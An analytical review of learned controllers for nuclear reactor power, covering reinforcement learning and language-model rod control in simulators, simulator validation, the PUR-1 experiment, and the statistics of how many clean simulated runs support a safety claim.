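The PID controller's derivative term made it vulnerable to noise because it amplifies rapid changes, and the optimisers had chosen its constant of 0.3 on a profile without noise. If the controller compares successive one-second readings without smoothing them, a noise level of 2% would produce commanded drum speeds with a standard deviation of almost 1 degree per second, about twice the limit. The drums would then run at full speed, in one direction or the other, in roughly 60% of the steps.

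Engineers normally smooth a noisy signal before it reaches a derivative term. Tunkle and colleagues acknowledge that practical controllers would probably use filtered measurements, and suggest testing this. The experiment so far shows only that the learned policies tolerate noise better than an unfiltered PID controller tuned without noise. All 50 repeats follow the same load profile, so they test the effect of different random readings but not of different power requests.

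Unnecessary movement wears out motors and valves even if the power stays on target, so reports of a controller's accuracy should also include how much it moves the equipment. Park's reward formula for a small modular reactor penalizes abrupt commands, but his learned controller still made rapid small movements, known as chattering. He attributes them to randomness that the training algorithm adds to commands to explore, which he says remained after training. That explanation is hard to reconcile with his description of the tested controller as a fixed set of 18 constants.

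### How delay turns corrections into oscillation

Delay can make a controller unstable even if every reading is accurate. Suppose power is 10 percentage points too high, and at each step the controller orders a correction equal to the error it reads. With up-to-date readings, the error disappears in one step. If the readings are one step old, the controller corrects again for an error it has already removed.

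| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current reading, full correction | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old reading, full correction | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Old reading, quarter correction | 10 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

In the second row, the power keeps swinging between 10 points too high and 10 points too low. If the controller corrected by more than the full error, each swing would be larger than the last. A smaller correction stops the oscillation but slows the response. Training without delay doesn't push a policy toward smaller corrections, because strong corrections work in that simulator.

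The Michigan policies also depend on exact timing. They estimate how fast power is changing from two readings that are always one second apart in the simulator. If a real instrument delivered the readings two seconds apart, power would appear to be changing twice as fast as it was. Tunkle and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend inputs that do not depend on a fixed interval, but they did not test irregular or late readings.

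### A learned signal added to a PID controller

Keeping the PID controller and having the policy add to its command can limit the damage from a bad policy. Rigby, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control*, did this for the temperature at a steam generator's outlet during simulated power ramps of 9% to 15% per minute. The policy supplies a feedforward signal, which compensates for the expected effect of a power change so that the PID controller has less error to correct.

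The tests compared two training algorithms. Deep Q-learning, which picks from a fixed list of commands, held the temperature well at steady state but responded inconsistently when it started away from its target. Proximal Policy Optimization, which can choose any value in a range, gave the best combination of steadiness and tracking. A dead zone around zero cancelled its smallest adjustments, which should also reduce wear.

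Rigby and colleagues then made the learned signal fail in two ways. The controller still performed well when the signal disappeared. It performed worse when the signal froze at its last value, because a frozen signal keeps pushing the plant in one direction and the PID controller has to work against it. In both cases the PID controller kept the plant stable and eventually returned it to a steady state. These faults test the loss of the learned component, which is a likely failure in service. Harmful commands that keep changing could be harder to counteract than a frozen signal.

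### Training with safety limits

Reinforcement learning normally maximises one reward, so a policy may briefly violate a limit if doing so improves tracking. Constrained reinforcement learning gives each limit its own penalty and increases that penalty while the policy keeps breaking the limit, until violations no longer increase the reward after penalties.

Park applied this method to a simulated 160-megawatt pressurised-water reactor with 24 state variables. The policy receives all 24, plus six other inputs such as the requested power and the accumulated error. It controls the rods' reactivity and the flow and temperature of the water entering the steam generator. The reward combines terms for power tracking, efficiency, smooth commands and fuel margin. Hard limits apply to the margin before a steam film forms on the fuel, the temperature of the fuel's metal cladding, and the rate of power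 change, which must not exceed 5% per minute.

Park's most accurate controller is an ensemble in which a PID controller moves the rods, the learned policy manages the steam side, a neural network predicts slow changes such as changes in xenon, and a safety filter adjusts commands that would break a limit. He tested it in two 50-minute scenarios, a pair of 20% steps in demand and a ramp from 100% to 50% and back. The simulated plant differed from the training model by roughly 10% in several properties, and its sensors were noisy. The ensemble's accumulated error was 75.6% lower than the baseline's for the steps and 73.5% lower for the ramp.

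Much of that improvement may have nothing to do with learning. Park describes the baseline's constants as conservative, and the ensemble's PID controller has an integral constant 2.9 times as large. When power settles at a new level, the integral term has to hold the rods in their new position, and its output is the integral constant multiplied by the accumulated error. The larger constant therefore needs about 65% less accumulated error to hold the rods in the same position, provided the power does not overshoot. Park argues that the safety filter makes such aggressive constants usable, but he did not test the faster PID controller alone, so the contribution of learning is unknown.

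The peak error is more worrying. In the step scenario it reached 40.4% with the ensemble, compared with 16.2% for the baseline. Park calls this a deliberate overshoot within the safe range and reports zero safety violations, citing a steam-film margin that never fell below 2.15 against a limit of 1.3. But by his own figures, the power must have changed far faster than the rate limit of 5% per minute. The root-mean-square error over the 3,000-second run was 1.54%, so the error could have stayed at 40% for only about four seconds. At the rate limit, removing even half of that error would take four minutes.

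Both scenarios are standard manoeuvres, and the 10% mismatch was tested with only one combination of altered properties. Park leaves turbine trips and loss of feedwater to future work. These would test the controller under real plant faults.

### Hundreds of two-day runs

Researchers at the French reactor builder Framatome and Université Paris-Saclay ran a much larger test. In *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) tested policies for a pressurised-water reactor on 500 random 48-hour load profiles. They trained every version of the policy with 20 different seeds, so their results show how much performance depends on chance in training.

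The policy controls boron, a neutron absorber dissolved in the cooling water, while a conventional controller moves the rods. The policy receives 52 numbers, including the xenon, iodine and power in six layers of the core and the demand for the next 30 minutes, and chooses how much boron or fresh water to add. It learns by supervised training, without a reward, to copy a model-predictive controller that can take up to a minute to calculate a single decision.

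The expert's examples cover only the states that the expert reaches, so small mistakes can lead the policy into states it has no examples for. The team therefore let each policy run the simulated reactor, recorded what the expert would have done in the resulting states, and added these examples to the training data. This raised the number of examples from about 80,000 to 115,000.

A run succeeded only if the axial offset stayed within 5 percentage points of its reference value throughout. The best version, which processes slow quantities such as xenon separately from fast ones such as power, succeeded in 97.4% of runs on average. Two ordinary networks succeeded in 94.2% and 93.6%. Even the best version would break the limit about once every 77 days if a plant operated continuously on profiles like those tested.

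The baseline is the expert, which scores 100% because the team chose only profiles it could complete within the limit. On a separate set of 500 profiles that even the expert could not complete within the limit, the best version's violations were about 20% larger than the expert's. The expert is a demanding baseline, but the study includes no comparison with PID control and reports no tests with noisy sensors or failed equipment.

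*Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026), a shorter version of the work, concluded that accurate copying does not guarantee safe operation. The policy that copied the expert most accurately stayed within the limit in 95.3% of 1,000 runs, compared with 97.8% for a less accurate one. With 20 seeds, the rates for the two designs were 97.0% and 97.4%, and the first no longer copied the expert most accurately, so much of the original gap was probably due to chance. The conclusion still has some support, since doubling the size of the ordinary network made it a better copy without making it any safer.

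In their hardest test, Beja-Battais and colleagues used 175 profiles with a new kind of demand, in which the requested power could reverse direction at short notice, as happens when a grid operator cancels a planned change. The expert could still handle all of them. Without retraining or a safety filter, the learned policies stayed within the limit in only 10% to 26% of runs on average, depending on the design. The version that had scored 97.4% averaged 24.8%, with a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points between seeds.

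## Do the results carry over to other starting states, other simulators and real reactors?

A different starting state, simulator or reactor could lower a policy's score as much as the new kind of demand did in Beja-Battais and colleagues' study. Researchers have tried few such changes. Lee and colleagues varied their single-shot test in three ways, but they retrained the language model each time, so their results are better evidence about the training method than about any finished policy. A learned model has helped control a real reactor, but only for small adjustments at low power.

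### Rods that start in other positions

Every run in the main Illinois test began with bank 1 fully withdrawn, at step 180, and bank 2 partway into the core, at step 100. The model did not receive these positions as inputs. Its commands specify the step at which a bank should stop, so their effect depends on where the bank starts. If the model has learned to send bank 2 to step 90 for a certain power reduction, it has learned a command that works by inserting the bank ten steps. In a steady reactor with bank 2 at step 110, the same command would insert the bank twenty steps and remove roughly twice as much reactivity. The test also does not cover a second request in a row, because the first command would already have moved the rods.

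To handle more than one starting position, Lee and colleagues added the positions to the inputs and retrained the model on 100,000 scenarios. Half began from the original positions and half from a mirrored arrangement, with bank 1 at step 100 and bank 2 at step 180. They then ran 2,000 tests from each arrangement, with the same distribution of requests.

| Result of the retrained version | Original start | Mirrored start |
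|---|---|---|
| Within ±1% | 67.3% | 58.4% |
| Within ±5% | 99.6% | 90.3% |
| Runs with an error above 10% | about 2 | about 36 |
| Mean error | 0.95% | 2.04% |
| Largest error | 10.5% | 21.2% |

Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to the layout of the simulated core. They say bank 1 has a larger effect per step than bank 2, so small errors in its position matter more when it does the fine control. They count six rod assemblies in bank 1 and four in bank 2, after extending the quarter of the core that KOMODO calculates to a full core. The count of six looks wrong, because one of bank 1's two rods sits in the corner that becomes the centre of the full core. Mirroring yields either one or four rods there, and neither number can make a total of six with the other rod. Bank 1 may still be the stronger bank, since a rod near the centre usually absorbs more neutrons. Calculating each bank's worth,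 the reactivity that its full insertion removes, would show which bank is stronger.

Another possible cause is the type of command. The retrained version moved both banks at once in 2 runs from the original positions and in 231 from the mirrored positions. Lee and colleagues call this a compensation strategy for cases where moving a single bank is less reliable. However, two-bank commands missed the ±5% tolerance in 52 of 75 cases in the main test. At that rate, 231 of them would produce about 160 of the 194 misses from the mirrored start, and the other commands would succeed about 98% of the time. The two-bank commands may therefore cause most of the gap. Success rates for each type of command would show whether they do, but the study reports only the number of each type.

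The study's broader claim is that the policy has learned to move whichever bank is where the rods have the most effect per step. The evidence for this is mixed. After the swap, the share of commands that moved only bank 1 rose from 18.4% to 41.4%, which fits the claim. But 47.1% of commands still moved only bank 2, even though it was now fully withdrawn.

Both arrangements were in the training data, so neither score measures performance from an unfamiliar position. A test with bank 2 at step 140, for example, would measure that and would need no retraining.

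The starting power never varied either. Lee and colleagues always set it to 1 and expressed the target as a fraction of it. In the earlier example, the controller had to remove 100 pcm to reduce power from 100% to 80%. A 20% reduction from half power is ten percentage points of full power and requires 50 pcm. A policy that receives "1 to 0.8" in both cases will issue the same command, so the reactor starting at half power will settle at 30% of full power instead of 40%, which is 25% below the target.

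### A variable time limit

The main test scored the power at a fixed time after the command. In another version, Lee and colleagues varied that time between 60 and 100 seconds and gave it to the model as an input. The success rate was 83.4% at a tolerance of ±5% but only 22.4% at ±1%, where the main version reached 92.0%.

They attribute the loss of precision to the harder task, but the smaller training set probably explains most of it. They generated 10,000 scenarios with variable times, a tenth of the number used for the main version. The fixed-time model trained on 10,000 examples scored 83.9% within ±5% and 26.2% within ±1%. The variable-time model scored about half a point lower within ±5% and four points lower within ±1%. Nobody has yet shown whether 100,000 variable-time examples would restore the precision.

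In an earlier attempt, the team left the language model unchanged and trained only a small network that fed it the time and the two power levels. In 52% of cases, the model's output was not a valid command, a failure that a conventional controller cannot have. Training part of the language model as well removed these failures from the test. A plant that used a language model would still need a rule for handling invalid commands, such as leaving the rods where they are.

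### What the PyRK result means

Huff (2015) introduced PyRK, an open-source simulator based on the point-kinetics equations, as a tool for quickly trying out reactor control and safety systems. Lee and colleagues report that their model was within ±1% of the requested power in more than 94% of 2,000 PyRK runs. They present this as transfer between simulators and say the model carried over a general principle of reactor behaviour.

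The team trained a new version on PyRK data, so the experiment does not support that reading. They started again from the general-purpose language model that they had used for KOMODO and trained it in two stages, first on valid commands alone and then on commands paired with power levels. A policy trained on KOMODO could not have been used for the PyRK task, because it outputs six numbers, three for each rod bank, while the task requires two, an amount of reactivity and the time over which to insert it. The result shows that the same training method can work with a second simulator, which is useful to anyone building such policies, but it does not show how a trained policy performs when the physics changes.

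The PyRK task was also much easier. The model specified the reactivity directly, so it did not have to choose between banks or learn how a rod's effect varies with its position. The KOMODO version, trained on the same number of examples (10,000), reached only 26.2% within ±1%. The PyRK insertions were all negative, from −2,000 to −10 pcm, so the test included no requests to raise power.

A proper transfer test would train a policy on one simulator and run it, unchanged, on another simulator's model of the same core. This is feasible because models of the same core already exist in two simulators. *Static and transient analyses of Advanced Power Reactor 1400 (APR1400) initial core* (Alnaqbi, Hartanto and colleagues, 2021) models a large pressurised-water reactor in both KOMODO and PARCS, a more established simulator. The same rod commands could run in both.

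### How engineers decide whether to trust a simulator

Verification checks whether a program solves its equations correctly. Engineers compare its results with exact solutions, finer calculations or other programs. Validation checks whether the equations describe the real machine well enough for a particular purpose. It requires measurements, preferably ones not used to adjust the model. A program that accurately solves the wrong equations can pass verification and fail validation.

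Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off a simulator's result could be. Engineers assign a plausible range to each imperfectly known input, such as the effect of a rod or the heat capacity of the fuel. They then run the simulator many times with values drawn from those ranges, which gives a spread of final powers for a single command. The 2,000 KOMODO runs do not provide this spread, because they vary the command and keep the reactor's properties fixed.

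Lee and colleagues describe KOMODO as validated, but the article they cite is titled *Development and verification of open reactor simulator ADPRES*, ADPRES being KOMODO's earlier name. The checks its users describe compare calculations with other calculations. *Pressurized water reactor mixed oxide/UO2 transient benchmark calculations* (2021) compares ADPRES with a more detailed simulation of neutron movement, and compares its power during transients with that of other simulators only qualitatively.

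Alnaqbi and colleagues report that, for steady conditions at almost zero power, the worth of each rod bank in KOMODO differed by at most about 4 pcm from PARCS and 6 pcm from a third program, SIMULATE-3. They also simulated an accident in which two banks leave the core within a tenth of a second. Power peaked at 201% of its rated value in KOMODO and 214% in PARCS. They call this excellent agreement, although the KOMODO peak was about 6% lower and therefore less cautious.

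All three programs used the same data on how the fuel and rods absorb neutrons, which came from a fourth program. An error in that data would shift all the results together, so comparing them would not reveal it. The team had also simplified the control rods, so even a perfect match would not confirm the bank worths of the actual plant. The comparison at almost zero power cannot reveal errors in temperature feedback, and the accident lasted only one second, whereas a slow change from 100% to 70% power depends on that feedback over a minute or more.

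### What KOMODO and PyRK leave out

KOMODO calculates power region by region but models the cooling water more simply. According to its *Theory and Background*, the program balances mass and energy in an enclosed channel, so water does not mix between neighbouring channels. KOMODO's published feature list does not include calculations of xenon or of fuel burnup, the gradual change in the fuel's composition as it is used. KOMODO may still be accurate, but its author wrote it mainly to give students a free simulator, and a plant's safety case would need evidence gathered specifically to support it.

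The features listed cover the core but not the steam generators or the turbine, which is a serious omission for a test of final power. In a pressurised-water plant, the turbine's demand for steam determines how much heat leaves the cooling water. If rods enter the core while the turbine keeps drawing the same amount of steam, the water returning to the core gets cooler. Cooler water normally adds reactivity, so power climbs back towards the turbine's demand, and the lasting effect of the rod movement is mostly a lower water temperature. A core model that holds the incoming water at a fixed temperature will instead show a lasting power reduction. A policy trained on such a model would need to be coordinated with the turbine before its commands had the expected effect in a plant. Park's simulated plant does include the steam side.

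PyRK is simpler still. As a point-kinetics program, it does not represent the top or bottom of the core, the hottest fuel rod or individual control rods, and it gives each component, such as the fuel or the coolant, a single temperature. It represents a particular design only through the numbers users enter. Huff demonstrates it on a sodium-cooled reactor, and its website refers to an analysis of a salt-cooled, pebble-fuelled reactor. Lee and colleagues call PyRK a system like a pressurised-water reactor, but any resemblance must come from the numbers they entered.

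Huff describes quality assurance by software tests, automatic checks that quantities have compatible units, and checks that some values lie within valid ranges. These catch programming mistakes but cannot establish that a result matches a reactor. In one example, Huff's text describes an insertion of half a dollar, which would be at most a few hundred pcm (one dollar is the reactivity needed for prompt criticality). But the input file specifies a change of 0.05 in k, which read literally is 5,000 pcm. The program accepts either value because both have valid units.

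### How an error in the model shifts the final power

A short calculation shows how accurate a simulator has to be for a single-shot score to carry over. Suppose each step of rod movement changes reactivity by w, and temperature feedback offsets an amount a for each percentage point of power. If the incoming water stays at a fixed temperature and xenon does not change, the power settles when the two effects balance. For a movement of s steps and a power change ΔP, this means

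w s = a ΔP.

A policy that has learned the simulator's values, w₀ and a₀, will choose s = a₀ ΔP* / w₀ to obtain a requested change ΔP*. In a reactor whose true values are w and a, the change will be

ΔP = ΔP* × (w/w₀) / (a/a₀).

The table applies this to three requests, all starting from 100% power. The policy's command is perfect for the simulator in every case. Each entry gives the final power, with the terminal power error in brackets.

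| True reactor compared with simulator | Request: 95% | Request: 70% | Request: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 95.0% (0%) | 70.0% (0%) | 50.0% (0%) |
| Rods 10% weaker | 95.5% (0.5%) | 73.0% (4.3%) | 55.0% (10.0%) |
| Feedback 10% weaker | 94.4% (0.6%) | 66.7% (4.8%) | 44.4% (11.1%) |
| Rods 10% stronger, feedback 10% weaker | 93.9% (1.2%) | 63.3% (9.5%) | 38.9% (22.2%) |
| Rods and feedback both 10% weaker | 95.0% (0%) | 70.0% (0%) | 50.0% (0%) |

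Errors in the simulator matter most for large reductions, where the main Illinois version scored 100%, and hardly matter for the small changes where it had all its misses. For a reduction to 50%, a 5% error in rod worth uses up the whole ±5% tolerance, even if the policy has learned the simulator perfectly.

The last row shows why matching the final power is not enough to validate a simulator. Two errors can cancel in the final power and still give the wrong temperatures. They will stop cancelling if one changes, for example as the fuel ages. Engineers therefore need to measure rod worth and temperature feedback separately.

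The same formula gives a rough uncertainty estimate. If the errors in w and a are small and independent, with relative standard deviations σ_w and σ_a, the terminal error has a standard deviation of about

σ = (|ΔP*| / P_target) × √(σ_w² + σ_a²).

If we assume, for illustration, that rod worth and feedback each have an uncertainty of 5%, σ is 1.8% for a reduction to 80% power and 7.1% for a reduction to 50%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the first reduction would almost always land within ±5%, but the second would do so only about half the time. This spread is across possible reactors. A given reactor has one true rod worth and one true feedback at any moment, so if the simulator is wrong about them, every large reduction in that plant will miss in the same direction, however many times it succeeded in simulation.

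A feedback policy could correct most of this error after measuring the power, as in the earlier example with weak drums. Rods that are stronger than expected would still make each correction too large, which can cause oscillation if there is also a delay.

To measure how sensitive their policy is to the strength of the rods, Lee and colleagues could change that strength in KOMODO's input by 5% or 10%, rerun the 2,000 commands and count the misses. They would not need to retrain the policy.

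### Conditions that the tests left out

Lee and colleagues do not claim that their model is ready to run a plant. They acknowledge that their results do not show how it would perform with sensor faults, degraded equipment or conditions outside the training data, and that it gives no indication of confidence in its commands.

A stuck rod bank is the simplest fault to work out. If a command to reduce power to 80% goes to a bank that does not move, power stays at 100% and the error is 25% of the target. A single-shot policy cannot detect this. Commands that move two banks in opposite directions are more dangerous. In the earlier example, where bank 1 removed 300 pcm and bank 2 added 280, the reactor gains 280 pcm if bank 1 sticks. With feedback of 5 pcm per percentage point, power would rise toward 156% of its starting level, and the protection system would have to stop the rise. None of the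 KOMODO results measures how often the policy issues commands that a single stuck bank would turn into a large power increase.

Slow rods are harder to assess because the outcome depends on timing. A bank that moves 40 steps at two steps per second takes 20 seconds, or 40 seconds at half speed. Both runs may end at the same power if the simulation runs long enough. With two banks, however, if one bank's motor is slow, the other bank's effect stays unbalanced for longer, and a score based only on the final state would miss any earlier peak.

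In the single-shot test, a faulty power reading at the start would carry through to the final power. If the gauge shows 100% when the true power is 97%, a command to remove 20 percentage points ends near 77% instead of 80%. The KOMODO runs included no such error, and neither Tunkle and colleagues nor Park reports a test with a gauge that was consistently wrong or stuck.

Xenon matters even in a run too short for its level to change. Two reactors at the same power can hold different amounts of it, depending on how they were run over the previous day or so, and operators offset the difference with rods or with boron in the water. Xenon history therefore changes the starting state, including the rod positions that the main Illinois test kept fixed. It can also change which part of the core produces the most power, and therefore the effect of moving a rod.

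The fuel changes over months. *Modeling of Reactor Kinetics and Dynamics* (Johnson, Lucas and Tsvetkov, 2010) distinguishes a reactor's behaviour over short times from the slower changes that come with burnup, and notes that a model of a full fuel cycle needs both. In a pressurised-water reactor, operators also reduce the boron in the cooling water as the fuel is used up, which strengthens the feedback from water temperature. If the total feedback became 50% stronger, a command that once lowered power from 100% to 80% would lower it only to about 87%, which is about 8% above the target. A policy trained on fresh fuel would need the fuel's age as an input or regular retraining.

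### The experiment on PUR-1

The July 2026 experiment on Purdue's PUR-1 reactor used real instruments and a real control rod. Idaho National Laboratory says the system moved an auxiliary rod to reduce small power fluctuations. The system linked supercomputers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. Nobody at the reactor moved a control rod by hand during the automatic adjustments.

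The learned model's exact role is less clear. The laboratory says the team trained it by reinforcement learning, ran it in software that simulates the reactor's physics, and used it to make the conventional control loop more autonomous, but not whether the model chose each rod movement or adjusted the loop that did. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) instead describes the learned model as the simulation. The laboratory's account is more direct and probably right. The University of Illinois also took part in this experiment, but the laboratory does not mention the language model that Lee and colleagues tested.

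Holding a low-power reactor steady is much easier than following demand in a power plant. The fuel barely warms and little xenon forms, so the feedback that determines the final power in the worked example has little effect. An auxiliary rod used for small corrections also doesn't need to cover the wide range of movements in the KOMODO test. But the experiment included things that no single-shot simulation does, such as a rod drive with its own mechanical behaviour and messages that took time to travel between states. Even a small demonstration can expose timing and communication faults that would not appear in a simulator.

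The announcement gives no tracking errors, running time or number of trials, and does not compare the loop's performance with and without the learned model. It therefore shows that the arrangement worked on a real reactor, but not how well or how reliably. Leaving final control to the reactor's safety systems was the right way to run the experiment, but it also meant that PUR-1's safety did not depend on the learned model being correct.

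Chris Ritter, who leads the laboratory's scientific computing and AI division, said that AI could eventually help operate a reactor safely "if you can model a reactor with enough fidelity". If the team published the predicted and measured power for each rod movement, the experiment could provide evidence of whether the model is accurate enough. A comparison at low power would test the model of the rod and the instruments, but not most of the temperature feedback.

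### Plans for PROMETHEUS

According to POWER, Idaho National Laboratory's director, John Wagner, told a House hearing in January 2026 that AI systems in the PROMETHEUS project would design, analyse, manufacture and operate a reactor "with minimal human intervention". He said this could speed up projects as much as fivefold. PROMETHEUS, the project behind the laboratory's partnership with Nvidia, had not yet demonstrated such a reactor.

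The plans do include measurements from real reactors to validate digital twins, which are detailed simulations of particular machines. One source is NRAD, a 300-kilowatt research reactor that the laboratory uses to examine nuclear fuel and materials. Another is MARVEL, a microreactor cooled by a mixture of sodium and potassium and designed to produce 85 kilowatts of electricity. As of February 2026, the laboratory expected to connect MARVEL to a small local power grid by late 2027 or early 2028. The partners also intend to speed up the laboratory's own simulation programs by running them on Nvidia's chips, which would make it quicker to repeat a test with many different rod worths and feedback strengths.

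MARVEL could provide a better test of learned load-following than PUR-1, since it should supply electricity to a grid whose demand varies. But its data would validate a simulator of MARVEL, not of a large pressurised-water reactor, which has different fuel, coolant and control rods. The policy that Lee and colleagues trained would need measurements from a large pressurised-water reactor.

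## How many simulated runs would a safety claim need?

Even if a simulator matched the reactor exactly, a set of runs without failures would only put an upper bound on the policy's failure probability. At 95% confidence, about 3,000 clean runs support a failure probability below one in a thousand, and about 30,000 support one below one in ten thousand. A fast simulator can complete either number of runs. It is harder to show that the runs represent the plant, and extra runs do not help.

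### The bound from a clean test

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent. It then passes all n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean test would take a lot of luck. So choose a small number α, such as 5%, and rule out every value of p that would give a clean test less than an α chance of happening. The largest value that survives satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = α, which gives

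p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/α) / n.

The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the bound is roughly 3/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, derive the same formula for safety systems and note that the approximation is conservative. The 95% confidence level means that if p were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would finish without a failure, not that there is a 95% chance that this particular policy's failure probability is below the bound.

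Lee and colleagues saw no severe excursions in 2,000 runs, so the upper bound on their rate is 0.15% of runs. A plant that changed power twice a day would make 730 changes a year, and 0.15% of those is about 1.1. The test therefore can't rule out about one severe excursion a year, though the true rate could be far lower.

A severe excursion, such as settling at 67% power after a request for 60%, is not an accident and does not necessarily bring the reactor near any safety limit. Lee and colleagues write that such errors would trigger protective actions in a real reactor. That may be true of an overshoot near full power, but the result would usually be a shutdown and some lost production.

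Fifty-three runs missed the ±5% tolerance. A two-sided version of the same calculation gives a 95% interval of about 2.0% to 3.5% for the miss rate, or 15 to 25 misses a year. More runs would narrow that interval but would not improve the policy.

| Failure probability to support | Clean runs at 95% confidence | Clean runs at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
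| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

### When a run fails

A single failure raises the number of runs needed to support a failure probability of one in a thousand per run, at 99% confidence, from 4,603 to 6,636, according to Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. In practice, a regulator would want the fault removed before testing continued. Littlewood and Wright show that repeating the original test on the corrected software is not always cautious, because it ignores the earlier failure. Under their alternative rule, the corrected software must pass 5,635 more runs if the failure came on the 1,000th run, or 2,033 more if it came on the 4,602nd.

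Their rule counts the old version's successes toward the new version and assumes that the repair introduces no new fault. That is a poor assumption for a learned policy, because the usual repair is retraining, which can change the policy's commands everywhere. The Illinois model, for example, became less precise from its original starting position after it was retrained on two positions. The count of successful runs should therefore restart from zero after retraining.

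Starting again many times also makes it more likely that a policy will pass by chance. A policy that fails once in a thousand runs has a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-run test. If a team trained 20 such policies and tested each on fresh scenarios, the chance of at least one passing would be 64%. The number of versions the team tried and discarded is therefore part of the evidence.

### What the bound assumes

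Running enough simulations is feasible. Lee and colleagues ran 100,000 just to create their largest training set, more than twice the number needed to claim a failure probability below one in ten thousand with 99% confidence. But IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, attaches conditions to the calculation. Bishop and Povyakalo list them: the test cases must have the same distribution as the demands in service, the runs must be independent, the testers must be able to detect every failure, and there must be more than 100 runs, with no failures. EDF Energy (2024), which operates Britain's nuclear power stations, gives the same conditions on distribution, independence and detection in its account of statistical testing.

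A mismatch between the test and the operational profile has a calculable cost. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, divide demands into classes. If class i makes up a share sᵢ of demands in service and had nᵢ clean tests, then a cautious bound is

p ≤ (largest value of sᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α).

About 380 of the 2,000 Illinois requests were for small power changes. If small changes made up four-fifths of requests in service, the upper bound on severe excursions would rise from 0.15% to 3 × 0.8/380, or 0.63%. The bound would then be between four and five severe excursions a year instead of one, even though the test produced none.

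The bound is most sensitive to errors in how often rare classes are expected to occur. In an example from the 2016 paper, a 3,000-test plan gives only 6 tests to a class that engineers expect in 0.2% of demands. If that class actually makes up 10.2% of demands, the bound rises from 0.1% to 4%. Adding 300 tests of that class brings it back down to 0.22%, so it is worth testing rare conditions far more often than they are expected to occur. An untested condition adds its whole share of demands to the bound. If a rod bank sticks in one of every 200 power changes and no test includes a stuck bank, the bound cannot fall below 0.5%.

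Treating the Illinois runs as independent is easy to defend, because each one started afresh. In a feedback test, the decisions within a run depend on one another, so each run counts as one test. Beja-Battais and colleagues used 500 profiles of 48 hours each. Even if none of the 500 runs had failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 0.6% per run, or about one failed run per year of continuous operation.

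The detection condition fails if the score misses some kinds of failure. For example, a score based only on the end of a run misses dangerous peaks in the middle. The bound also applies only to the exact policy that was tested. For a language model, the policy includes the setting that controls how randomly it picks its output and its numerical precision, which engineers sometimes reduce to fit a model onto smaller hardware.

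### A floor that more runs cannot lower

Let δ be the probability that a run passes in the simulator but would fail in the plant. The plant's failure probability can then be as high as

p_plant ≤ p_simulator + δ,

and more runs shrink only the first term. With δ at 0.1%, the bound is 0.2% after 3,000 clean runs, 0.11% after 30,000 and 0.101% after 300,000. The last 270,000 runs have bought almost nothing.

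In the earlier table of simulator errors, when temperature feedback was 10% weaker than simulated, every reduction from full to half power caused a severe excursion. If one in a hundred requests is for that reduction, a plant with the weaker feedback would have a severe excursion on at least 1% of requests, and a million clean simulated runs would not reveal it.

Measuring δ takes plant data, and the same arithmetic applies. To show with 95% confidence that δ is below 0.1%, engineers would need about 3,000 power changes in which the command passed in both the simulator and the plant. At two a day, that would take about four years. Engineers can shorten that time by validating the simulator's physics separately, but the claim then depends on the argument about the physics rather than on the number of runs.

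### The test of Sizewell B's protection software

Engineers have used this kind of test on real safety software at Sizewell B, a pressurised-water reactor in England. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, they put the final version of the computer-based protection system through 5,000 simulated demands to support a failure probability of one in a thousand at 99% confidence. That claim requires 4,603 demands without a failure, and 5,000 without a failure would give an upper bound of 0.092%. The engineers could test only part of the system because the hardware for the rest was not available.

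Littlewood and Wright describe the plan for what is almost certainly the same test, although they don't name the plant. Each demand was a set of sensor readings that required the reactor to shut down and stay safe. The utility volunteered to do the test, and the licence was based on qualitative arguments. One in a thousand was an acceptable target because the plant had other lines of defence, including a simple secondary system that used no software.

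That test was easier to interpret than a test of a learned controller. The correct response to every demand was a shutdown, so nobody had to decide how much overshoot was tolerable. The software also returned to the same initial state after each shutdown, which supports treating the demands as independent. If the chance of failure is one in a thousand per demand or power change, a protection system that faces one demand a year fails about once in a thousand years, while a control policy that makes two power changes a day fails about once every 16 months.

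The developers of the UK EPR, the reactor design under construction at Hinkley Point C, proposed 5,000 tests on the protection equipment and suggested investigating up to 50,000 on a simulator as research, according to *GDA Issue GI-UKEPR-CI-02* from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. If all 50,000 passed, they would support a claim that the probability of failure is below one in ten thousand, at 99% confidence. That claim would cover the real equipment only if engineers could show that the simulator behaves like it.

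### How far testing can go

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that testing cannot establish the reliability that the most critical systems need, such as less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in airliners. They consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure. The observer's probability that it will run for another t hours is

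t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of lasting that long again. An observer would therefore need to see a billion hours of failure-free operation before giving even odds to another billion.

A similar formula applies to separate runs. If every value of p is considered equally likely before testing, then after n clean runs the probability that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For the Illinois policy, this gives a 73% chance of a year without a severe excursion, assuming that the simulator and the mix of requests are right. An operator may find this more useful than the 0.15% bound, but it depends on the initial assumption about p.

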